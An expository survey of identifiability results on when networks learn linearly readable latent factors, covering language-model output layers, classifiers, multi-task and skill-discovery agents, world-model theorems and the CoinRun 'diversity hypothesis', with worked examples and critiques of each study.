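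Language models easily have enough labels. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 dimensions in its last layer and a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Roeder and colleagues also argue that if we draw the output weights at random, the differences have zero probability of being dependent, just as three random points in a plane have zero probability of falling on one line. They expect the differences to stay independent as training updates the weights.

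An untrained language model therefore already meets the condition. So does a model trained only on weather reports, if it has the usual vocabulary and random starting weights. This "diversity condition", as the paper calls it, concerns the output weights, and by itself it can't be used to distinguish a broad corpus from a narrow one.

The breadth of the training data does affect which inputs the result covers. The equation in the second step holds only for inputs on which the two networks agree, and two models trained on weather reports may make different predictions on poetry. A broader corpus extends the agreement to more kinds of text, but the guarantee for each text does not change.

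The condition is also weak because it allows the weight differences to be nearly parallel. For example, (1, 0) and (1, 0.001) are independent, so they satisfy it. But recovering the second activation from them requires subtracting one log-ratio from the other and dividing by 0.001. If one of these log-ratios differs by 0.01 between two networks, their second activations could differ by 10. Trained networks never match exactly, so nearly parallel differences matter a great deal in practice. A narrow corpus might well produce them, but the theorem doesn't address this.

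### Classes as environments

To connect a classifier with the true factors, we need a model of where its inputs come from. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, place the latent factors z on a sphere in d dimensions. Each class is an environment with its own point v on the sphere, and its examples scatter around v with a density proportional to exp(κ v·z). This is roughly a bell curve wrapped around the sphere, and a larger κ makes the cluster tighter. A continuous map then turns each z into an input x, and no two different z give the same x.

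They assume that all classes are equally common and have the same κ. The log-ratio of the probabilities of classes a and b is then κ(v_a − v_b)·z, which is linear in the factors. Training minimises *cross-entropy*, a penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. With unlimited data, the best possible classifier matches the true probabilities, so its log-ratios equal the true ones. If the differences between the class points span all d dimensions, the last hidden layer must be a linear function of z.

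The theorem's spanning condition concerns the true class points, so it is a property of the data. If a thousand classes were spread around the equator of a globe, all the differences between them would lie in the equatorial plane, and the labels couldn't be used to tell whether z is in the northern or southern hemisphere. Four classes that don't lie in one plane would be enough. Reizinger and colleagues also prove a version in which every training example has its own label, and conclude that an almost arbitrary classification task can recover the factors. The task can't be completely arbitrary, because classes that all lie in one plane, like those on the equator, don't meet the spanning condition.

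They tested the theorem on artificial data by fitting a linear map from the learned representation to the true factors.

| Simulation | Variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| 5 dimensions, 100 classes, κ = 10 | 99.8% |
| The same with 10 classes | 97.5% |
| The same with 10,000 classes | 99.8% |
| The same with 10 dimensions | 97.2% |
| The same with 20 dimensions | 82.1% |
| The same with tighter clusters (κ = 50) | 65.5% |
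| Laplace distribution, which violates the assumptions | 85.4% |
| Normal distribution, which violates the assumptions | 99.6% |

Increasing the number of classes from 100 to 10,000 made no difference, which makes sense if 100 classes already span the space. The simulations with 20 dimensions and with tight clusters met the theorem's assumptions, so their low scores must come from finite data or imperfect training. Violating an assumption sometimes lowered scores less than these problems did.

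Reizinger and colleagues next trained networks to name the category of simple objects in standard image datasets, then used linear maps to predict other factors from the networks' features. On dSprites, a dataset of white shapes on a black background, the predicted and true positions had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.92 when the predictions used raw pixels. For object size in Shapes 3D, the correlation was 0.99, compared with 0.21 from raw pixels. On real photographs of objects on a robot arm, the correlation was lower, at 0.83 for horizontal position and 0.71 for vertical position.

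The theorem can't explain all of this. dSprites has only three shapes, so its labels can fix at most two directions. Each shape appears equally often in every position, so the labels give no information about position, yet the network's representation contains it. The network's architecture may be responsible, or its 512-dimensional last layer may have been large enough to keep information that the labels didn't require.

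Evidence from everyday photographs is weaker. The researchers used two networks trained on ImageNet to predict properties that human annotators had marked as present or absent. In most cases they did significantly better than chance, but they could also predict some properties, such as whether an image was unusually dark, from raw pixels or an untrained network.

The labels can be measurements of behavior instead of classes. *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis* (Schneider, Lee and Mathis, 2022) describes networks trained on recordings from rats' brains, with the rat's position and direction on a track as the auxiliary variable. Linear maps between different rats' representations fitted better than they did with rival methods. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the typical error in predicting a rat's position rose from 5.8 cm to 44.7 cm. Shuffling kept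 the number and variety of the labels but removed their relationship to the brain activity.

### Where the corpus enters

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to the concepts behind a text in *I Predict Therefore I Am*. They point out that the result of Roeder and colleagues and a later one by Marconato and colleagues (2024) relate models only to each other. In their model, discrete concepts such as tense, topic and language generate both the preceding text x and the next token y. The concepts can depend on one another in any way, but x and y must be independent once the concepts are known. The concepts must therefore include everything in the text that helps predict the next token, even details that nobody would call a concept, such as the spelling of a surname.

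Let c₁ to c_k be all the possible combinations of concept values. The theorem says that

f(x) ≈ A [log p(c₁ | x), …, log p(c_k | x)] + b

where p(c | x) is the *posterior*, the probability of a combination given the text, and A and b are the same for every text. A linear map of the log posteriors therefore approximates the representation.

The proof begins with Bayes' rule, which gives log p(y | x) = log p(c | x) + log p(y | c) − log p(c | x, y) for any combination c. We average this over the combinations, weighting each by p(c | y), its probability given the token alone. Subtracting the result for a reference token y₀ from the result for another token yⱼ gives

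(g(yⱼ) − g(y₀))·f(x) = Σᵢ [p(cᵢ | yⱼ) − p(cᵢ | y₀)] log p(cᵢ | x) + a constant − a remainder

The left side is the log-ratio from before. If D is the matrix of the differences in square brackets, with one row per token, solving for f(x) gives A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹D. L contains the output weights and is almost certainly invertible whatever the corpus, but D depends on the corpus because it describes how the probable concepts change from one token to another.

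Suppose the only concepts are language (English or French) and register (formal or informal). In a mixed corpus, "le" makes both French combinations more probable and a section sign (§) makes both formal ones more probable, so their rows of D point in different directions. Now suppose all the French text is law and all the English text is casual chat. Only two combinations occur, and each token can only shift probability from one to the other. Every row of D is then a multiple of (1, −1), so by the formula the representation can vary only along a line. Language and register can't be separated, even if the output weights span every dimension.

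A theorem about diverse text would therefore need D to satisfy a spanning condition. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) restates the 2025 theorem with such a condition, requiring a k × k matrix of these differences to be invertible. No corpus can satisfy this, because probabilities add up to 1 and so the entries in each difference add up to 0. D can have at most k − 1 independent directions, which would be enough to recover all the posteriors because they also add up to 1.

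### Conditions and tests for language models

As Liu and colleagues state it, the 2025 theorem has no such condition on D. It requires the following:

- The output-weight differences for M + 1 tokens span all M dimensions.
- The text and the next token together nearly determine the concepts. The most probable combination has probability 1 − ε, and ε approaches 0.
- The concept probabilities p(c | y) differ little between these tokens. The *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, must shrink faster than 1/|log ε|.
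- For a given text, switching between these tokens changes the log posterior of each combination by at most δ, which also approaches 0.

The last two conditions make the remainder vanish, but the third also requires the entries of D, which carry the information about concepts, to be small. In an example with a single yes-or-no concept and two equally common tokens, "yes" has probability 0.6 given one token and 0.5 given the other, and the text determines the answer almost completely, with log ε = −10. The term containing D is then about +1 when the text indicates "yes" and −1 when it indicates "no", a difference of 2. The true log-ratio of the tokens only changes from log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 to log(0.4/0.5) = −0.22, a difference of 0.4, so the remainder must cancel most of the D term.

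Replacing 0.6 with 0.51 makes both swings about ten times smaller, but one is still five times the other, so the error shrinks but not relative to what the formula is supposed to explain. *Concept Component Analysis* includes a lemma proving that the D term goes to zero under similar conditions. A small remainder is therefore poor evidence that the theorem's matrix A describes how a model encodes concepts.

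Liu and colleagues estimate the remainder in real models using probes for 27 concepts. The distances between concept probabilities are at most 0.29, and the product of distance and |log ε| is below 0.09 for every concept. But the product is small mainly because they estimate ε as 0.75, which makes |log ε| about 0.29, whereas the theorem is about ε near 0. Liu and colleagues describe the estimate as a rough substitute for the true quantity, so it doesn't establish whether the condition holds.

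Nobody knows the true concepts behind real text, so their main test checks a consequence of the theorem. It uses 27 concepts, each a contrast between two groups of words, such as male and female ("actor", "actress"), English and French ("April", "avril") or present and past ("accept", "accepted"). For each contrast, they compute the average difference between the representations of the two groups and train a linear probe to tell the groups apart. Each probe should align with its own difference and much less with the other 26.

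They found this pattern in models from the Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. It persisted when they used half of the word pairs for the differences and the other half for the probes, and probes trained on random labels didn't reproduce it. Eight other contrasts, including good versus bad, gave similar results. This is good evidence that the final layer represents these contrasts linearly, but weaker evidence that it encodes log posteriors, because a probe that separates two groups often points along the difference between their averages, whatever the representation encodes.

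The theorem also covers only the last layer, so it doesn't explain linear concept representations in intermediate layers. Liu and colleagues note that such representations often emerge there, and that some weaken or change before the output.

### From combinations to single concepts

Even perfectly recovered posteriors over combinations would be awkward to use. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, far more than any of these models' last layers have dimensions. To find the probability of one concept, we would have to sum the probabilities of half the combinations, which is not a linear operation on their logarithms.

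*Concept Component Analysis* replaces the long list with one entry for each value of each concept, so twenty yes-or-no concepts need only 40 entries. Its theorem requires the text alone to nearly determine every concept. When it does, little dependence remains between the concepts, and the log posterior of a combination is close to the sum of the log posteriors of its parts. The theorem's only other conditions are the one on output weights and the one that keeps concept probabilities similar between tokens. It again has no spanning condition on D.

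This theorem still leaves the concepts linearly mixed. To separate them, the paper trains an autoencoder that resembles an SAE but favours explanations with only a few probable concepts. The code represents log probabilities, where 0 means that a concept is certain, so the sparsity penalty applies to an approximation of the code's exponential. In models from the Pythia, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, the features' correlations with the output of supervised probes on the 27 contrasts were about 0.70 to 0.80, compared with about 0.60 to 0.70 for most SAEs. On 113 classification tasks with few training examples, the new features often did better than SAEs, but the differences were not statistically significant.

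The advantage over SAEs may also depend on training and scoring details. In 2025, Liu and colleagues tested an SAE of a type used in this comparison. It averaged 0.76 on the same contrasts in the largest Pythia model that both papers used.

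## How many tasks or skills can reveal the state of the world

Classifiers and language models learn from a single question with many possible answers, such as which token comes next. An agent usually has to answer many questions about the same situation, such as whether it can reach the coin and whether it should jump before the enemy arrives. Theorists have proved that an agent that does enough of these tasks well must have learned something about the state of the world. For agents that classify or explore, the theorems show that the learned features recover the latent factors up to a linear map. For agents that pursue goals, they show only that an outsider could work out the rules of the world from the agent's behaviour, which guarantees much less about its features.

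### Locating a point by its distance from several lines

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, consider a network that receives a stream of noisy readings and has to answer several yes-or-no questions about the true values behind them. In the game, the coin's height c and the enemy's distance e might each lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Each reading adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to both numbers. A fixed function, possibly a very curved one, then turns the noisy pair into an observation, and no two pairs give the same observation. For each question, the network has to tell which side of a particular straight line in the plane of c and e the true point is on.

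They call a network optimal if it gives the correct probability of "yes" for every question, given the readings so far. Such a network must encode the best estimate of all D factors if three conditions hold:

- There are at least as many tasks as factors.
- The directions perpendicular to the boundaries span all D dimensions.
- The noise is not zero.

The best estimate, μ, is the average of the readings before the curved function distorted them. If we ignore the edges of the range, the true point after t readings is distributed around μ with a standard deviation of σ/√t. The probability of "yes" therefore depends only on how far μ is from the line, so we can calculate that distance from each probability.

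Suppose σ is 0.2 and the network has received four readings, so σ/√t is 0.1. The first question is whether c is greater than 0, and the second is whether 0.6c + 0.8e is greater than 0.1. The network outputs probabilities of 0.977 and 0.841. A bell curve has 97.7% of its area below two standard deviations and 84.1% below one, so μ must be two standard deviations (0.2) beyond the first line and one (0.1) beyond the second. Therefore c = 0.2 and 0.6c + 0.8e = 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which gives e = 0.1.

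With only one of the two distances, the point could be anywhere on a line. If the second question had been whether c is greater than 0.1, the network would again have output 0.841, and we would have learned nothing about the enemy. Even a thousand questions about the coin alone would tell us nothing about the enemy. This is the spanning condition applied to tasks instead of environments.

The argument also depends on the noise. Without it, an optimal network would answer every question with 0 or 1, so it would give the same answer for a point just across a line as for a point far beyond it.

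For any number of tasks, the formula is

μ = (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ[(σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(Ŷ) + b]

where Ŷ is the list of answers, Φ⁻¹ turns each one into a number of standard deviations, C has one perpendicular direction per row, and b holds the lines' offsets. With more tasks than factors, this is a least-squares fit. Extra tasks are therefore useful when the network is imperfect: if its errors are independent and average zero, the error in the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N for N tasks.

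A linear probe can recover μ almost as well. Networks like these compute each probability by applying a sigmoid to a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer. The sigmoid has nearly the same shape as Φ, so each score is nearly proportional to a distance. In the example, treating the scores as exactly proportional to the distances gives (0.22, 0.08) instead of (0.20, 0.10).

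When there are many more random tasks than factors, the directions that the probe uses for different factors also become perpendicular. With only the two tasks above, the probe reads c along the direction (1, 0) in the space of scores and e along (−0.75, 1.25), which are 121 degrees apart. Vafidis and colleagues call a representation with perpendicular directions "disentangled", even if individual neurons mix factors. For example, a layer whose two neurons compute c + e and c − e would qualify.

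### Experiments with more and fewer tasks

To test the theorem, Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which update their activations with each new reading, on problems with two factors. A fixed network with random weights first scrambled the readings. After training, the researchers fitted a linear probe on three quadrants of the factor plane and tested it on the fourth. Across five networks, the probe explained a median of 96% of the variance in the fourth quadrant, compared with 97% when fitted on all four. Averaging 20 readings with noise of 0.2 would explain only about 98%, so the networks came close to the limit.

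Scores rose as the number of tasks grew, and the gap between familiar and unfamiliar quadrants shrank. A GPT-2-style transformer already performed very well with two tasks, the minimum for two factors. With more factors, both transformers and recurrent networks did badly when they had fewer tasks than factors. The transformers became almost perfect once they had as many tasks as factors, but the recurrent networks often needed more. The theorem covers only optimal networks, so it cannot predict how quickly a given architecture will approach the optimum.

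More noise could partly make up for fewer tasks. Recurrent networks trained on 3 tasks with extra noise matched networks trained on 12 with less, although the extra noise lowered their task accuracy to the low 90s. Recurrent networks trained without noise did not form the two-dimensional map of the factors that the others formed. But noise isn't always necessary in practice. Vafidis and colleagues cite Johnston and Fusi (2023), who found linearly readable factors in noise-free feedforward networks trained on many tasks.

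Most units in both the recurrent network and the transformer still responded to some combination of the two factors, so someone who examined them one at a time might conclude that training on many tasks had failed to separate the factors. Vafidis and colleagues suggest that measures based on single neurons can miss this kind of structure.

In *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning*, Maziarka and colleagues (2021) trained feedforward networks on automatically generated tasks and applied standard measures of disentanglement. They concluded that disentanglement appears naturally during multi-task training. Their networks did not build up an estimate from successive readings, so the benefit of many tasks isn't limited to networks that do.

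The tasks of Vafidis and colleagues fit the theorem closely because every boundary is straight in the factors that the probe is later used to find. If the boundaries were straight and the noise Gaussian in another pair of quantities, the network would recover those instead. The proof can be extended to curved boundaries if they are nearly straight at the scale of the noise.

Vafidis and colleagues accept that the tasks partly determine which factors there are to find, and expect richer tasks to produce finer-grained representations. They also suggest that a shared range of everyday tasks could explain why different networks, including large language models, learn concepts that people recognise. This is a conjecture, since their experiments used only a few factors, which they chose themselves.

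### Skills that an agent invents for itself

In the experiments so far, a researcher supplied the tasks. An agent can also create variety for itself through *unsupervised skill discovery*, in which it receives no reward from the game and learns a repertoire of behaviours, or skills, that have different effects. Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, developed a method of this kind called *contrastive successor features*. It has four parts:

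1. The program draws a skill z at random from the vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, and the agent acts on that skill.
2. An encoder φ turns each observation o into d features, and the difference φ(o′) − φ(o) measures how the features changed between one observation and the next.
3. A critic guesses the skill from this change. It gives each candidate skill a weight of exp[(φ(o′) − φ(o))·z], and training adjusts the encoder so that the true skill gets more of the total weight.
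4. The agent receives (φ(o′) − φ(o))·z as its reward, so it learns to change the features in the direction of the skill.

Suppose there are two features and three candidate skills, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and one step changes the features by (0.8, 0.6). The critic assigns the skills probabilities of about 50%, 40% and 10%. If the agent was following the first skill, it receives a reward of 0.8. It can earn more by moving only in the first direction, which also makes the skill easier for the critic to identify.

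*Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Reizinger, Mucsányi et al., 2025) proves that this method can recover the true state s up to a linear map. The proof uses the skill as an auxiliary variable. Each skill makes some changes of state more likely than others, so the cross-entropy theorem for classifiers applies with skills as the classes.

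The theorem assumes that each change of state s′ − s has length 1 and is distributed around the skill z with density proportional to exp(κ z·(s′ − s)). It also assumes that, across all skills, changes in every direction are equally common. If the encoder and critic reach the best possible score, then φ(o′) − φ(o) = A(s′ − s) for a single matrix A, so φ(o) − As stays the same from each state to the next. If every state can be reached from every other, φ(o) − As is the same for all states, and the features equal As plus a constant.

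As with class labels, the differences between the skills must also span all d dimensions, which takes at least d + 1 skills.

Reizinger and colleagues call a set of skills *diverse* if an ideal critic could always infer the skill from two consecutive states. They also offer a weaker definition: any two skills must lead to different distributions of outcomes. Only the weaker definition fits the theorem's other assumptions. Under the density above, every change has some chance of occurring under every skill, so even an ideal critic could not be certain which skill the agent was following.

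The assumption about the length and spread of the changes is harder to justify, since a robot doesn't move the same distance at every step. Reizinger and colleagues support it with earlier measurements in which changes in the *learned features* roughly follow the assumed distribution. This is encouraging, but the assumption is about the true states, and the learned features reliably reflect those only if the theorem's conclusion already holds.

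The theorem also assumes that the skills are diverse. According to *Task Adaptation from Skills* (2024), methods that maximise the mutual information between skills and states, a broad family that includes contrastive successor features, don't necessarily produce diverse and separable skills. An agent trained this way might therefore fail to meet the condition for recovery even if it does well on its training objective.

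### Tests on simulated robots

Reizinger and colleagues tested the method on simulated bodies from two standard collections, MuJoCo and DeepMind Control. Because a simulator records the true state, they could fit a linear map from the learned features to that state and measure how much of its variance the map explained. For a half-cheetah, an ant and a quadruped whose encoders received the state directly, the fit was strong for both the features and their changes. For a quadruped whose encoder received only pixels, the fit was still strong for the features but more moderate for their changes.

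The pixel result is more informative, because an encoder that receives the true state could get a perfect score by copying its input. Reizinger and colleagues reply that nothing in the training objective obviously rewards copying, and that the encoder might have discarded some of the state. But they had also added skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, to help recovery. The architecture could therefore account for some of the success.

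They then varied the number of skills available to the ant, whose state has 29 dimensions. They compared fixed sets of 3, 5, 10, 29, 100 and 500 skills with the usual method of drawing new skills throughout training. Small fixed sets gave a clearly worse linear fit, while larger ones recovered the state well without resampling. This pattern supports the theorem, because the encoder's architecture was the same each time. The theorem requires at least 30 skills for a 29-dimensional state, so the sets of 3, 5, 10 and 29 are all too small.

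However, an ant with few skills also explored less of its surroundings, so the poor fit could mean either that the skills didn't span enough directions, as the theorem would predict, or that the encoder trained on too narrow a range of states. Giving every encoder equally wide-ranging data and varying only the number of skills could separate these explanations.

The encoder also needs enough features to recover the state. With 2, 5 or 15 features, no linear map can reconstruct a state that varies in all 29 dimensions, and encoders with too few features recovered the state poorly. The ant's skills still transferred well to a new task. Smaller feature spaces tended to transfer better, although 29 features did better than the sizes on either side of it. An agent can therefore be useful without representing the whole state, so good performance alone is weak evidence that the state has been recovered.

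### Why random behaviour does not count as diverse

Many reinforcement learning methods encourage varied behaviour by rewarding *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable the agent's actions are. But Reizinger and colleagues prove that a policy with the maximum possible entropy is not diverse in their sense.

A policy of this kind chooses every action with equal probability, whatever the skill. State changes then have the same distribution under every skill, so the critic can't infer anything from them. The policy also can't maximise the reward. Suppose the agent's random actions change the features by (0.3, 0) on average. It earns 0.3 for the skill (1, 0) but −0.3 for the skill (−1, 0), and the average over all skills is zero. An agent that changed the features by (0.3, 0) for the first skill and (−0.3, 0) for the second would earn 0.3 for both.

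In the game, a player who presses buttons at random may see many different screens. That variety counts as sample coverage, but it doesn't help this learner because none of it depends on the skill. The lemma concerns only complete randomness, so it doesn't prove that a small entropy reward is harmful. Reizinger and colleagues use it more loosely to argue against strong entropy rewards in skill learning.

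They also argue that the critic should infer the skill from the agent's movement rather than its location. Some methods use location and reward φ(o)·z. This pushes the features of consecutive states towards the same direction z, so the two states may end up with the same features. Rewarding the change in features prevents this, because the change between two states with the same features is zero.

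### What competence at many goals implies

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask in *General agents contain world models* what a capable agent must have learned, whatever its architecture or training. The agent acts in a world with a finite number of states and can get from any state to any other. The world's rules are its *transition probabilities* P(s′ | s, a), each giving the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. They define a *world model* as an approximate table of these probabilities.

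A goal in this setting is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the ledge and then the coin, or a choice between several sequences. The number of steps is its *depth*. The agent must achieve every goal up to depth n with at least 1 − δ times the best possible success rate. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can set such an agent goals and watch its actions can then estimate each transition probability with an error of at most

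√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method uses goals that force a choice. Suppose a jump to a certain ledge succeeds 35% of the time. We offer the agent two ways to succeed: press A now and then land at most k of the next 20 jumps, or press B now and then land more than k of them. The agent can't change the odds of landing a jump, so only its choice of button matters.

| k | Chance of at most k landings | Chance of more than k landings | Better first button |
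|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 75% | B |
| 6 | 42% | 58% | B |
| 7 | 60% | 40% | A |
| 8 | 76% | 24% | A |

The agent switches buttons at k = 7, so we can estimate the chance of landing as 7/20, or 0.35. An agent that guaranteed only 80% of the best success rate would still have to press the same buttons, because 42% is less than 80% of 58%, and 40% is less than 80% of 60%. Repeating the process for every state and action gives the whole table.

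The error bound shrinks slowly as goal depth increases. For P = 0.35 and δ = 0.2, it is 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.0075 at depth 10,001. The bound also allows large relative errors for rare events, so an agent can be competent without modelling them accurately. An agent whose goals concern only the next step need not have a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that even optimal behaviour by such an agent may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

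They tested a version of the method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth they tried, the agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agent learned to handle goals of greater depth n. The agent had learned from random actions. This kind of data is useless for discovering skills, but it was enough for learning the rules of this small world.

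Richens and colleagues say their theorem applies to a "sufficiently diverse" set of tasks. But the goals in the proof all have the same form and differ mainly in the threshold k. The proof requires just n of them, so an agent could meet its conditions while handling only a very narrow range of tasks.

An agent also needs less knowledge to be competent at many goals than to be competent in many environments. Richens and colleagues cite an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024), which shows that an agent that adapts to enough shifts in its environment must have learned a *causal* model. Suppose the wall's height influences the coin's height within the same time step. The transition probabilities show which combinations of heights occur, but they would usually fit equally well if the coin's height influenced the wall's. An agent can plan perfectly for any goal without knowing which height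 influences the other, until someone changes one of them independently.

### A world model that nobody can read from the activations

In this theorem, "recoverable" means that the agent's *behaviour* determines the transition probabilities. The recovery procedure doesn't examine the network's internals. It is also given a list of the world's states, so it doesn't discover any latent factors. In principle, the agent could be an enormous lookup table that pairs every goal and history with an action. We could extract the same world model from this table, although it would have no features to interpret.

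Richens and colleagues state that the theorem does not establish how an agent uses its world model, or whether it uses one to plan. They contrast their method with probes and SAEs, which map activations to features. Their method doesn't need access to a network's weights, but a probe might find knowledge that it may miss because the agent doesn't act on it.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that sometimes act randomly or can't fully observe their world. Agents that sometimes act randomly still reveal the transition probabilities if δ is less than one half, though the error bound is larger. For deterministic agents, Cifuentes also needs far fewer goals, each a choice between two sequences, and the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n instead of 1/√n.

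The theorem's extension to partly observed worlds requires very little of an agent's representations, and holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. In the proof, the best strategy is to choose the first button correctly and then press buttons at random forever, since random actions will eventually lead to every ledge and there is no time limit. The agent uses its knowledge of the world only to make that first choice. It never needs to represent where it is, and may achieve the goal without knowing that it has.

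Cifuentes expects the theorem might fail if agents also had to achieve their goals quickly. It does fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of the true state. An agent that sees the same thing everywhere could then be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying world.

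## The claim from reinforcement learning that diverse levels give readable features

The diversity hypothesis began with a single trained network, whereas the theorems about agents concern idealised learners. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata, Carter, Goh and Olah (2020) examined an agent that plays CoinRun and could interpret the features in one of its layers. They could interpret very little when they trained the same kind of agent on far fewer levels.

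### An agent built for inspection

In CoinRun, the player runs to the right, jumps over lava, dodges enemies and buzzsaws, and collects a coin at the end of the level. A program generates each level's layout at random, but the artwork and rules stay the same. Adding levels therefore increases sample coverage but adds almost no breadth.

The agent has no memory and chooses among nine actions using a single picture of 64 by 64 pixels. The shades of two small squares in the top left corner show how fast it is moving. The picture passes through five *convolutional* layers, which apply the same weights at every position, and then through ordinary layers. The network outputs action probabilities and a *value function*, which estimates the agent's chance of finishing the level, discounted slightly for each step this will take. After about two billion steps of training, the agent failed roughly one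 level in 200.

Hilton and colleagues chose the architecture partly to make the network easier to read. Using 5 convolutional layers instead of 12 seemed to help most. It concentrated the object-detecting features in the third layer, instead of spreading them over several layers among less readable features. So even in this study, the data weren't the only influence on readability.

### How the researchers found the features

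The third layer has 32 *channels*, each a grid of activations covering the screen. To find out which ones matter, the researchers used *attribution*, which divides the value function's output among the activations of a layer. A simple method multiplies each activation by the slope of the value function at that point, but this can miss important activations. Suppose a coin detector has an activation of 2, and the value rises by 0.1 as the activation goes from 0 to 1 and then levels off. At 2 the slope is zero, so the method attributes none of the value to the coin detector.

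*Integrated gradients* avoids this by averaging the slope along the straight path from zero to the actual activations. In the example, the slope is 0.1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.05, so the coin's attribution is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. The attributions of all the activations add up to F(a) − F(0), where F is the function that turns the layer's activations a into the value.

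The researchers then used *non-negative matrix factorisation* to reduce the 32 channels to eight features. They started with a table of attributions, with a row for each position on a few thousand screens and a column for each channel. Attributions can be negative, so they put the positive and negative parts in separate rows. The method approximates each row as a weighted sum of eight patterns, using no negative numbers. Each pattern tended to consist almost entirely of one channel, so the method mostly selected the channels that mattered.

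They named each feature by looking at the patches of screen where it was most active. Names such as "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" and "enemy moving left" were only approximate. The coin feature also responds to the speed display in the top left corner when the agent is running right at full speed. Another feature often responds to platforms with no buzzsaw on them, although buzzsaws appear in all the patches where it is most active.

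Still, the features helped explain the agent's mistakes. At one point the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as if it were a coin. At another, it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the crouching agent looked like a buzzsaw.

### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues had much more trouble interpreting the other four convolutional layers. The early layers seemed to consist mostly of memorised colour configurations, which are enough to pick out the game's few visual patterns. The later layers seemed to mix combinations of objects in ways that were hard to decipher.

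The third layer locates objects, and the level generator randomises the positions of objects. The artwork doesn't vary, and the game's dynamics follow a few simple rules. The match between what the layer detects and what varies in training led the researchers to the diversity hypothesis, that a network usually develops readable features at a given level of abstraction, such as that of objects, if and only if its training data vary enough at that level.

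Their argument for "only if" is that people can interpret a feature only if it is fairly general. A network that sees the same few situations repeatedly can memorise them, so training does not push it to develop general features.

They don't believe the "if" direction holds strictly, because a network has no reason to represent something irrelevant to its task, however much that thing varies. They claim that diversity is usually enough in practice, because a lack of diversity is usually what prevents networks from generalising. The exception for irrelevant features is reasonable, but it makes the "if" direction hard to refute. When a varied training set fails to produce a readable feature, a defender can always reply that the task didn't require it. A fair test would have to specify in advance which features the task requires.

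### From 100 levels to 100,000

The researchers first retrained the agent on a fixed set of 100 levels. Its value function's estimates rose smoothly as it played, which suggests that the agent had memorised how many steps were left in each level. The features used for these estimates responded mainly to irrelevant background objects.

They then trained two models at each of seven level counts, and two of the researchers independently rated the eight features of each model. The raters considered how consistently a feature focused on the same objects and whether its attributions made sense. The table shows the percentage of features they judged interpretable and each model's success rate on levels not used in its training.

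| Training levels | Model 1: rater A, rater B | Model 2: rater A, rater B | Average rating | Success on unseen levels: model 1, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.5, 8.75 | 15, 3.75 | 20% | 61.8%, 64.1% |
| 300 | 22.5, 8.75 | 13.75, 6.25 | 13% | 67.0%, 67.6% |
| 1,000 | 11.25, 10 | 15, 21.25 | 14% | 74.9%, 73.5% |
| 3,000 | 45, 26.25 | 23.75, 45 | 35% | 89.9%, 90.4% |
| 10,000 | 90, 56.25 | 53.75, 72.5 | 68% | 97.5%, 97.4% |
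| 30,000 | 75, 90 | 90, 83.75 | 85% | 98.7%, 98.9% |
| 100,000 | 91.25, 70 | 96.25, 77.5 | 84% | 99.3%, 99.4% |

All the models completed more than 99% of their training levels, so the models trained on few levels had learned those levels well without learning to play the game in general.

The raters often disagreed. At 100 levels, one judged 52.5% of the first model's features interpretable and the other 8.75%. Their scores for the same model differed by 17 percentage points on average, and at three of the seven level counts they disagreed about which model was more readable. Without the 52.5% score, the average at 100 levels would be about 9%, so the apparent dip between 100 and 300 levels probably isn't real.

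The overall trend is much larger than this noise. Models trained on 1,000 levels or fewer scored at most 52.5% with either rater, while those trained on 30,000 or more scored at least 70%. But readability did not always rise with success on unseen levels. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, success rose by about 11 points with no clear improvement in the ratings.

Hilton and colleagues admit several flaws in the experiment. The raters didn't know the number of levels but could partly guess it from the smoothness of the value function. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which introduces some selection bias. The process was "subjective and noisy", and the researchers describe the results as mainly illustrative.

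Another problem with the ratings is that raters marked features down if background objects affected their value, since such objects shouldn't matter. But a network that has memorised 100 levels may use a background object to tell how far it is from the end. Even if a person could describe this feature accurately and predict what it does, it would get a low score. The ratings therefore partly measure whether the network relies on sensible cues, which is close to what success on unseen levels measures, so some of the relationship between readability and generalisation may come from the scoring.

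### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

A rater's approval doesn't establish that the network uses a feature in the way its name suggests, so the researchers tested this by editing the network to remove one feature at a time. They multiplied the next layer's weights by P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖², where v is the feature's direction among the channels. This removes the part of the activations along v and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. They then ran each agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused its failures.

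| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
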